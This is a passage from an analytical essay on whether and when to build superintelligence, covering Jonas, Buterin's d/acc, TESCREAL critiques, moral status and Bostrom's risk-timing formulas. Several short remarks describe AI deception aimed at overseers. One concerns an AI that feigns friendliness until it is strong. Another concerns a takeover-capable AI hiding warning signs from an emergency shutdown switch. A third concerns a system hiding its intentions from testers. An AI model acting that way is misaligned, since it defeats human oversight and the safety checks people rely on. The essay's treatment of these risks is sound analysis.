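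A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further than Barnett's essay. Its writer is comfortable with many scenarios in which AI risk rises by a non-negligible amount, as long as progress speeds up. With some caveats, the writer is also largely comfortable with human disempowerment, and regards wanting to keep humans in control as arbitrary speciesism. The writer also makes some unusual forecasts. The writer doubts that an AI would pretend to be friendly until it was strong enough to attack, and expects peace to depend more on whether humans and AIs have incentives to cooperate than on whether they share values.

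Teslo presents these values and forecasts separately, and says that together they matter at least as much as whether other people share Teslo's overall estimate of existential risk. This is a useful warning about p(doom), because someone who doesn't mind losing control to AI can agree with Teslo about every probability and still want the opposite policy.

Some people who want speed are less relaxed about the danger. In an online discussion of Bostrom's recent work on when to build superintelligence, one opponent of a pause admitted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. The same person thought it ghastly, whatever the risk, to let vast numbers of people who might never exist outweigh everyone now alive. But a reader could accept that moral point and still favor a pause, because people now alive would be the first victims of a catastrophe.

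### Jonas and the case for heeding the worse forecast

In the 1970s, the German-born American philosopher Hans Jonas took the opposite attitude to new technology. In *Technology and Responsibility*, he observed that all previous ethics had treated the human condition as fixed. Modern technology can alter human nature and the planet, often irreversibly, so he thought people needed a new duty to act in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

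Jonas derived from this duty the rule that when forecasts conflict, people should listen to those who warn of catastrophe. He called the method a heuristics of fear, meaning that people should deliberately imagine the worst to discover what they most need to protect.

Jonas's rule is stricter than the precautionary principle, which people often confuse with it. Under that principle, governments may act against a serious danger before the science is conclusive, then adjust their measures as they learn more. Bertrand Guillaume explains in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019) that Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away, so the mere possibility of catastrophe was enough reason to act. A government following the precautionary principle might pause AI until researchers had better evidence of its safety, while a strict follower of Jonas might never build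 superintelligence, because no amount of evidence could rule out catastrophe.

Jonas also answered the objection that earlier alarms proved false. In a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterward if things turned out well. This is a fair defense of warnings that people acted on, but anyone whose prediction was simply wrong could also use it as an excuse.

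Andreessen considers the precautionary principle deeply immoral. He says it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire, and he blames it for the West's failure to build more nuclear power stations, which he considers perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. The nuclear example supports his argument because where countries burned coal instead, the smoke killed people. Regulators who consider only the dangers of a new technology will miss those of the old one it would have replaced.

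The same problem affects Jonas's rule, because catastrophe can follow from either choice. Suppose one expert warns that superintelligence will kill everyone, and another warns that without it humanity will die in an engineered pandemic. Heeding whoever predicts catastrophe is then no guide to what to do. A defender of Jonas can answer that the ordinary costs of delay, however terrible, leave humanity in existence, whereas extinction doesn't. That answers Andreessen's point about preventable deaths but not the pandemic warning, since a pandemic could also cause extinction. To choose between two possible extinctions, people have to ask which is more likely, a question that Jonas hoped to avoid.

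Jonas's rule also depends on a judgment that successionists reject, which is that life on Earth reached its highest form in human beings. He concluded that humans have a duty to preserve both nature and themselves. Guillaume finds this reasoning problematic and thinks Jonas never quite managed to do without religion. Sutton could accept Jonas's argument about irreversibility and still ask why the permanence of human life is what we should protect.

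Critics have accused Jonas of favoring authoritarian rule for the planet's sake, though Dinneen (2014) disputes this in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*. The worry about authoritarian rule also applies to AI, because somebody would have to enforce a worldwide ban, perhaps indefinitely, and a government strong enough to do that could itself be dangerous.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

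Yudkowsky and Soares love technology but still want to hold some of it back. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a view somewhere between theirs and Andreessen's. He thinks technology and growth have been massively good for humanity and that it is hard to overstate how much is lost by delaying them. But he also fears that superintelligent AI could kill people or permanently disempower them.

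Buterin calls his position d/acc, and its "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect against harm, especially those that don't require giving more power to a central authority. In *d/acc* (2025), he illustrates this by imagining a new virus in 2042. Cheap air testers detect it, filters and ventilation slow its spread, and anyone can download instructions for making a vaccine. Only some people wear masks, but the outbreak dies out within two months without a lockdown order.

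Buterin explains the idea by removing one part at a time. Without the emphasis on defense, everyone gets powerful weapons, and the world is constantly at risk of disaster or of falling under the control of whoever offers protection. Without decentralization, the authorities in charge of safety can themselves become the danger, and he cites the possibility that government-funded research caused the Covid pandemic. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of progress, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. He grants that restraint has sometimes worked, as it has so far with the spread of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think it can work forever.

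Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They argued that better air filters and vaccines would be very welcome if superintelligence were half a century away, but that it might be only a few years off, and then people would have to slow down the dangerous technology as well. Buterin largely accepted this. He would start by making people legally liable for harm done by the AI they use, sell or build. He would extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacked to cause a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it.

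If that wasn't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He suggests fitting industrial AI hardware with chips that would shut it down unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. Permission would cover all the machines or none, so no country could exempt its own. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work, and that having the ability to make such a cut, without using it, would do developers little harm.

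Andreessen and Buterin both celebrate technology and want humans to stay in charge of it. Andreessen is confident that humans will, while Buterin thinks it depends on which technologies people build first. He prefers AI that extends human minds, under constant human direction, to AI that acts on its own.

Separating defense from attack may be harder than Buterin's pandemic example suggests. An air filter protects people no matter who made the virus, but an AI that is good at designing vaccines may also be good at designing diseases. Filters don't help against an AI that gains power by persuading people or by making itself indispensable. The emergency switch would help in those cases only if people noticed the danger in time. Buterin imagines using it when an AI close to superintelligence gives warning signs, but an AI capable of planning a takeover would have a strong reason to hide them.

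## The view that intelligence is no measure of worth

Yudkowsky fears superintelligence and Andreessen welcomes it, but both regard intelligence as the main source of human achievement. Some critics think people who fear AI and people who welcome it are making the same mistake. They say powerful people have long used intelligence to decide whose lives mattered, and they suspect the habit survives in the way people talk about AI.

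### How people have used intelligence to rank one another

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave sets out the history behind this suspicion. He finds that people have often used the concept of intelligence to justify ruling over others. Aristotle held that people with more reason were born to rule and that those who lacked it were slaves by nature. He ranked men above women and humans above animals on the same grounds.

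This argument mattered less over the next two thousand years, when Christians prized piety and kings claimed their thrones by birth or divine right. Europeans revived it when they built empires and needed to justify seizing other people's land. If colonized peoples were "half-devil and half-child", as Rudyard Kipling put it, then ruling them could look like a duty. The Victorian clergyman Frederic Farrar complained that "primitive peoples" had not "added one iota" to human knowledge, and people used this supposed failure to excuse even the extermination of the Tasmanians.

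Nineteenth-century scientists tried to support these rankings by measuring skulls, but the measurements didn't fit. Francis Galton then argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that people inherit their mental ability and that it determines their success. He later coined the word "eugenics" for improving the human stock through breeding. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised a forerunner of the IQ test, which he meant only for finding children who needed special teaching. American psychologists who belonged to the eugenics movement turned it into a way of ranking everyone.

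During the First World War, psychologists tested the intelligence of 1.75 million US Army recruits. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results in a 1923 book that ranked groups by intelligence, with northern Europeans at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. His work contributed to immigration laws that kept out many eastern European Jews as Nazism was gaining strength. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of racial differences was baseless.

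Cave thinks this history still affects how people talk about AI. In a 2014 article, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and two other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Cave replies that for most of the past two thousand years people would have thought this plainly false. In the 18th century they might have credited hard work and thrift, and even Galton thought achievement needed zeal as well as ability. The claim is true only if "intelligence" covers every human talent, as it nearly does in Tegmark's broad definition.

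Cave also uses this history to explain the fear of superintelligence. He argues that people who have learned that the clever are natural masters will readily imagine clever machines enslaving them. He cites the researcher Kate Crawford's observation that the people warning most loudly about superintelligence were affluent white men. Cave suggests that these men have the most to lose because claims of superior intelligence have justified their position for centuries, whereas other people already live under somebody who claims to be superior.

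This is a hypothesis, and Cave offers no survey showing that less privileged people worry less. Page, Sutton and Verdon belong to much the same elite but welcome superintelligence, so privilege alone can't explain the fear. Explaining the fear this way also wouldn't show that it is mistaken, and Cave doesn't say it would. Cave wrote in *AI vs IQ*, a book review, that he "used to be a sceptic" about machines transforming history, largely because he distrusted the "quasi-religious awe" around the idea.

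People can also fear superintelligence without admiring it, just as they can fear a dictator without thinking he deserves his power. The orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky accepts, contradicts Aristotle because it implies that the most intelligent being in the universe might want something worthless. Yudkowsky and Cave agree that intelligence doesn't give anyone a right to rule.

The history is more awkward for Sutton, who thinks a universe with more intelligence is better. The people who ranked others by intelligence nearly always put themselves at the top, which is good reason to distrust such rankings, though it doesn't refute him. Successionists are an exception, because they rank their own species second.

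### TESCREAL and the charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres make a more direct accusation. They argue that the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, grew out of a group of overlapping movements. They call the group TESCREAL, after the movements' initials:

- Transhumanism, which holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically.
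- Extropianism, the first organized transhumanist movement, which flourished in the early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism, which expects AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people.
- Cosmism, which looks forward to settling space and re-engineering the universe.
- Rationalism, the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve human reasoning.
- Effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good.
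- Longtermism, which treats effects on the distant future as one of the most important considerations in ethics.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a 2024 paper in which Gebru and Torres trace the values behind AGI to 20th-century British and American eugenics. Torres explained this history in a conversation with Gebru, published by Truthdig as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Early eugenicists tried to control who had children, so that traits they approved of would spread over many generations. Some then asked why they should stop at perfecting humanity if they could create something better than human. From the 1970s, genetic engineering promised a quicker method, and modern transhumanism emerged soon afterward. The best-known link between eugenics and transhumanism is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and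 became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later.

Gebru and Torres also point out that Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism and had close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists. Gebru found the link between these movements and AGI clearest in the work of Ben Goertzel, a modern cosmist who helped popularize the term "AGI" and who, she says, wanted to build it to create posthumans. Torres says that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that revived the dispute over race and intelligence. Torres adds that Peter Singer, who inspired many effective altruists, defended ending the lives of some disabled newborns.

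The evidence for a historical connection is good, but the evidence about present attitudes is harder to judge. Torres describes one article as a catalogue of the more shocking examples, which can't show how common these attitudes are. In the most damaging example, a 1996 email to an Extropian mailing list, Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologized in January 2023, repudiated the email and said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term.

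An idea's origins also don't show that it is false. Galton developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression while studying heredity, and scientists can use them without endorsing eugenics. The worst wrongs of eugenics were the sterilization of people against their will by governments and the false claims about whole groups that governments used to justify it. A transhumanist who wants adults to be free to enhance themselves needn't repeat either. Torres answers that such a program would restrict freedom in practice. That could happen if parents who refused to select for intelligence found that their children couldn't get jobs, for example. But this would be a good objection even if no eugenicist had ever supported transhumanism.

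Ozy Brennan, a writer in the effective altruist community, thinks the acronym TESCREAL is useful up to a point. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, such as the belief that citizens should choose their leaders. An outsider might likewise notice that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect the future to become very strange very quickly and think that intelligence descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held all of them, when an effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

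Brennan also disputes the idea that these movements rely on tiny chances of enormous disasters. Gebru recalls someone telling her more than ten years ago that preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone was the most important task, even if the chance of it happening was minuscule, because so many people might live in the future. Brennan replies that people who devote their lives to AI risk generally expect powerful AI soon and don't think the danger is remote. Christiano's estimates support this. Brennan does not answer the charge about eugenics. Andreessen for a time called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter, as Truthdig noted.

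Torres concludes that accelerationists and "doomers" want much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. If so, the deepest disagreement about values is between both groups and the many people who don't want a posthuman future at all. Torres's conclusion fits Yudkowsky and Andreessen fairly well, but not Yudkowsky and Sutton, who would probably disagree about whether a brilliant civilization without feelings was worth having.

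In the October 2026 essay that objected to the word "successionism", Torres claimed that many people who reject successionism still want posthumans to replace biological humans. Torres gives the example of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploaded minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", though he added that uploading carries risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. The remark shows that Amodei takes posthumans seriously, but not that he prefers replacement to coexistence.

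Torres's other main example is Yudkowsky, who once asked whether humans were "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. This seems to conflict with his later statement that human extinction would be a tragedy in itself. He may want people to change gradually and willingly, but object to an AI killing them. Torres thinks it matters that neither outcome leaves any biological humans.

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, had already compared these hopes with the older eugenics. Eugenicists wanted certain groups within the species to dominate the others, whereas transhumanists such as the investor Peter Thiel apparently want a new species to take over. When an interviewer asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated at length before saying yes. He added that he wants people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, though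 he would rather keep his body than become a computer program. Torres reserves the term "digital eugenics" for giving up biology altogether, either by uploading minds or by building separate AIs to replace humanity.

The comparison is strongest when people decide whose lives should continue. It applies fairly well to the biologist at Faggella's symposium who said that only a select group of people would survive a merger with AI, but poorly to someone who wants a better memory or a longer life and doesn't mind if others go without.

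### Moral status and cognitive ability

The philosophical question behind these accusations is whether a being matters more because it can think better. In philosophy, a being's moral status is how much it matters in its own right. Most philosophers give a sheep some moral status and a person more, and many explain the difference by the mental abilities of each.

Jeff McMahan defended a view of this kind in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He argued that killing a person is especially wrong because of psychological capacities such as self-awareness. Some people's cognitive disabilities are so severe that their capacities are no greater than those of some animals. McMahan concluded that nothing in these people's own nature gives them a much stronger claim to life than those animals have. He thought this showed partly that humans treat animals far too badly, and partly that they may overestimate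 the difference in status between these people and animals.

The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, replied in a 2005 paper, "At the Margins of Moral Personhood", that moral status needn't depend on what someone can do, because it can come from relationships. She likened being human to belonging to a family, and argued that every human being is some mother's child. She also thought that philosophers who compared people like Sesha with animals knew very little about such people. Sesha doesn't speak, but she loves music and shows great affection for the people around her.

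McMahan's side can answer that a relationship gives reasons only to those who are part of it. Sesha's mother has a special reason to protect her, but that doesn't explain why a stranger from another planet should. Kittay's point about families is more persuasive as an account of what humans owe one another, and it covers even an orphan whom nobody loves, since the orphan was also somebody's child. It leaves the status of machines open, because being born human might be enough for full moral status without being the only way to get it.

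In a 2009 paper on human enhancement, the philosopher Allen Buchanan doubted that better minds bring higher moral status. If they do, superintelligent beings might matter more than people. Buchanan thinks of personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and be held to account has the same status as everyone else who can. Being better at these things makes no difference, just as a brilliant judge has no stronger right to life than a confused juror.

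Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, defends the opposite view in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2012). He compares moral status to classes at a language school. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal in ability, but one who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. Similarly, all humans might have equal moral status even if a being with vastly greater powers of reasoning, which he calls a post-person, had a higher status.

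Buchanan had also asked how anyone could have more protection than persons, whom morality already treats as inviolable. Agar borrows McMahan's answer that inviolability comes in degrees. For example, it might be right to sacrifice a few nuclear plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. Even if it would be right to kill one innocent person to save a million others, it might be wrong to kill a post-person to save them.

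Agar's hardest problem is to say what ability would give a being this higher status. He thinks people can't describe it, because anyone who properly understood the new kind of reasoning would already be capable of it. He relies instead on an inductive argument. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more, so there is probably a further level above us. He compares this with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which is based on only one inhabited planet, whereas he has three levels to reason from.

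Three levels are still very few, and they don't clearly form a series. Sheep can feel, unlike rocks, and only persons can give reasons for what they do. Each step depends on a new kind of ability, but a faster or deeper reasoner may just have more of an ability that persons already have. Agar would reply that a sheep couldn't have foreseen the importance of giving reasons either. This is true, but it makes his claim almost impossible to test.

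He also recommends deferring to sincere, more intelligent beings about who has what status. Cave's history should make people wary of this advice. The eugenicists who ranked humanity benefited from their own rankings, and sincerity is not enough of a safeguard when judges benefit from the verdict.

Agar concludes from his view that creating post-persons would be wrong, even if they treated everyone exactly as they deserved. People feed carrots to rabbits, and they give monkeys diseases to find treatments for humans. Post-persons might be equally justified in experimenting on ordinary people, and they would probably use the resulting treatments on themselves first, just as doctors would treat every human with Parkinson's disease before treating a monkey. Nobody has a duty to create beings with such demanding needs, so people can avoid the problem by not creating them.

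This argument assumes that animal experiments are justified, which Singer and many others would dispute. It also gives no weight to the good lives that post-persons would miss, which Shiller would count as a loss. But it shows that someone can believe intelligence raises moral status and still have a strong reason not to build a superintelligence.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from people harmed now

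Many critics add that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, through biased decisions, misinformation or loss of privacy. Cave similarly complained that commentators worried about lawyers' jobs when poor and marginalized people were more likely to suffer. Gebru has called talk of existential threats a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI.

The fullest academic treatment of this charge is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs the charge as follows.

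1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It allows technology executives to dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps AI companies turn public discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harm AI does today.
3. So it distracts people from dealing with the harm AI does today.

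The conclusion follows from the premises, but Swoboda and colleagues find the premises largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT's success explains this more simply than warnings about doom do. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and other present harms, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Attention also needn't be fixed, since fear of one danger can make people take others more seriously. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, regulators worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which might do nothing to stop an AI takeover.

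Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risks, so he has an interest in the answer. The examples also show only that politicians still dealt with present harms, not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made that comparison for public opinion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about existential threats from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

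Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they rated as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third, larger experiment found no such effect.

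These experiments count against the simple idea that people have room for only one worry about AI. The post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, goes too far when it cites them to say that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Reading five headlines once is very different from following years of news coverage, and Gebru's complaint is largely about money and power, which the experiments didn't measure.

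Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who sympathizes with those who fear an AI takeover, concluded in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from people concerned with present harms. He had expected to find such calls on both sides. He considers it an open empirical question whether more attention to extinction leaves less for everything else.

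He also thinks the dispute depends on whether the danger is real. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, has dismissed it as a "ghost story". If she is right, any money spent on it is wasted. But if the chance of a takeover is anywhere near Christiano's estimate, the people AI harms now are also among those it might kill, so they have as much reason as anyone to want others to work on preventing it.

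## How much risk of extinction different values allow

People who agree on the chance of disaster can still disagree about whether to build superintelligence, because they hold different values. Philosophers and economists have developed formulas that use these values to calculate the highest risk a person should accept. The results range from far below 1% to 97%, depending on the values.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

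Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made the classic calculation from the impersonal view, on which the lives of people who may never exist also count. He estimated how many possible lives are lost for each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The loss is about 10²⁹ lives if computers built around its stars could run human minds, and more than ten trillion if each star could support only ten billion ordinary humans.

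Bostrom concluded from those numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though they seem to favor moving as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades, so a delay would waste only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. He wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

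Bostrom doesn't show how he got this figure, but it is easy to check. Let *s* be the chance that humanity survives to settle space if it hurries, Δ the amount that waiting adds to that chance, *T* the number of years the good future would last and *D* the length of the delay. If every year of that future is equally valuable, waiting is better when

$$(s+\Delta)(T-D) > sT, \quad\text{or}\quad D < \frac{T\,\Delta}{s+\Delta}$$

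With *T* = 1 billion years, *s* = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the limit is exactly 10 million years, which supports the figure. The figure is, if anything, cautious, because a longer future or a lower initial chance of survival raises the limit (to nearly 20 million years at *s* = 0.5).

Bostrom thought his conclusion could survive some discounting, which means giving less weight to later benefits, but a constant yearly rate would overturn it. At 1% a year, postponing the whole future by one year loses 1% of its value, so cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about a year. Utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting because they think a life matters equally whenever it is lived.

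The same essay also considers the person-affecting view, which here counts only people alive now. On that view, sudden extinction in 2003 would have taken an average of 40 years of life from each of some six billion people. Bostrom called this a large disaster, but one comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. The speed of technological progress also matters much more on this view, since living people can enjoy a wonderful future only if it arrives before they die. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance that it will at less than 1%. He concluded that someone with this view has to weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of their dying in a catastrophe.

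### Surgery or Russian roulette

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to dangerous surgery on a patient with a fatal heart condition. It rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Because people now alive will otherwise die of age or disease, Bostrom answers Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

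His first model offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. People who kept that rate for life would live for about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

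$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40, \quad\text{or}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

If aging proved harder to cure and success gave people only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The general formula is

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

where *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (here 1/40), *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1400), and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life afterward were twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

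The 97% figure assumes that people care as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year. For people who don't, Bostrom's appendix discounts later years at a rate ρ. The highest acceptable risk of extinction for launching now rather than never then becomes 1 − (*m*₁ + ρ)/(*m*₀ + ρ), which is about 44% at a discount rate of 3% a year. Someone who would accept a 50% risk without discounting would therefore refuse it at that rate. Discounting favors caution here because most of the benefit lies centuries away, while a failed launch would kill people at once. In the 2003 calculation, it favored speed because it increased the loss from delay.

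According to the model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, under the given assumptions. When a reader of the LessWrong version took this to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, Bostrom replied that the model shows only the effect on life expectancy. It ignores how the benefits are distributed and whether people want a thousandth year of life as much as a fiftieth. The paper also warns that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. The misreading is somewhat understandable, since the paper's table of risk limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

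### How long to wait

A patient may do better to wait for a more skillful surgeon. In Bostrom's second model, safety research steadily reduces the danger, so that a launch after *t* years carries a risk of *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*). Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which the risk shrinks (a fall of 10% a year means *r* is about 0.105). Life expectancy is then

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1-p_0 e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

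The first term is the time people can expect to live during the wait. The second is the time they can expect after a successful launch, multiplied by their chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. Life expectancy is highest at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

and if this comes out negative, the best time is now. Rearranging it gives a simpler rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). That level is about 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year, and about 3% if it halves every year. The starting risk affects only how long people have to wait.

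| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's own table mistakenly has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A LessWrong reader found the error by rerunning the model. The longest waits come when the risk is high and research lowers it slowly. If research is fast, the risk soon falls enough that there is little reason to keep waiting, and if research achieves nothing, people grow older while the risk stays the same.

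A model that counts only living people would not lead to postponing the launch forever. Under the rule for launching, the target stays the same while the risk keeps falling, so people who redid the calculation a year later would arrive at the same date. The reader who found the slip had also suspected that each year's population would choose the same delay again, so that the launch never happened.

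Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects it to improve fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they deploy it widely, because they could then study the system itself and use it to help with safety research. In one of his scenarios, that system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once it exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to pause for about nine months once the system exists. If people could also speed up its arrival, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would then launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have.

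The advice to hurry depends on that burst of progress, and Bostrom chose its size to illustrate the point. A system that can hide its intentions from its testers might give them false confidence instead, and they would then have hurried toward the danger without any benefit.

Even people with the same values and the same forecast can prefer different launch dates. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to anyone's life. A woman of 80 with eight years left could accept a risk of up to 71% (1 − 8/28), while her grandson with 60 years left could accept only 25% (1 − 60/80). Bostrom says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a society which gives priority to its worst-off members should therefore move faster. He adds that the grandmother may want to wait for her grandson's sake, while the grandson may want to hurry for hers,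 and guesses that such feelings roughly cancel out.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, found the paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it considers only people alive today, and looks at their well-being when it should look at what they want. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would find the question absurd and wouldn't accept even 1%.

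Häggström also calls Bostrom's statement that he is adopting the person-affecting view a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions while other people act on them. This criticism has some merit. Bostrom told readers on LessWrong that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that he was examining one part of a complicated ethics at a time. But in his conclusion he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only on one moral view. Häggström is less fair when he says that Bostrom sometimes favors launching at once despite a 95% risk. In the basic model, that happens only where safety research makes no progress, so waiting can't help.

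Häggström's most important objection is that developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, just as a surgeon needs the patient's permission. Bostrom never mentions consent. Voters can end a pause they regret, but extinction is permanent, which weakens the reply that nobody has asked the dying whether they consent to a pause either. No value of *x* settles this objection, because a gamble can be a good bet for people without a company being entitled to make it on their behalf.

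Jan Kulveit raised a related problem in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which is that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they can understand. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the paper's moral outlook to that of somebody willing to kill anyone who stood in the way of his own survival. He said that earlier generations who reasoned like this would have risked everything on remote chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments behave much more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

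Both of them can be right. Another commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people would wait eight months before launch and could expect to live another 1,120 years. The more generous people would wait 11 years and could expect to live another 1,008. Giving up those 112 years would lower the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to about 6%. In every case in Bostrom's table, the same 10% sacrifice would add at least four years to the wait. So a little concern for future generations, without the full impersonal view, could be enough for people to abandon Bostrom's preference for short delays.

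In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the share of the population that dies. The simple model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 97% of people die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The commenter who noticed this expected almost everyone to find the second deal monstrous. Yet the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the survivors of the second could have descendants. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. Those are good reasons to reject the lottery, but accepting them means accepting the critics' point that life expectancy is only part of what matters.

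Other readers questioned whether everyone would get the new medicine, since it might be expensive or governments might keep it for their own citizens. If a tenth of humanity got 1,400 years and everyone else still got 40, the average would be 176 years and the limit would fall from 97% to 77%. If only one person in a hundred benefited, the limit would be 25%, and the other 99 would face that risk for no gain. The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. One commenter warned that a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Anyone who would rather die than live like that should accept less risk than the formula allows.

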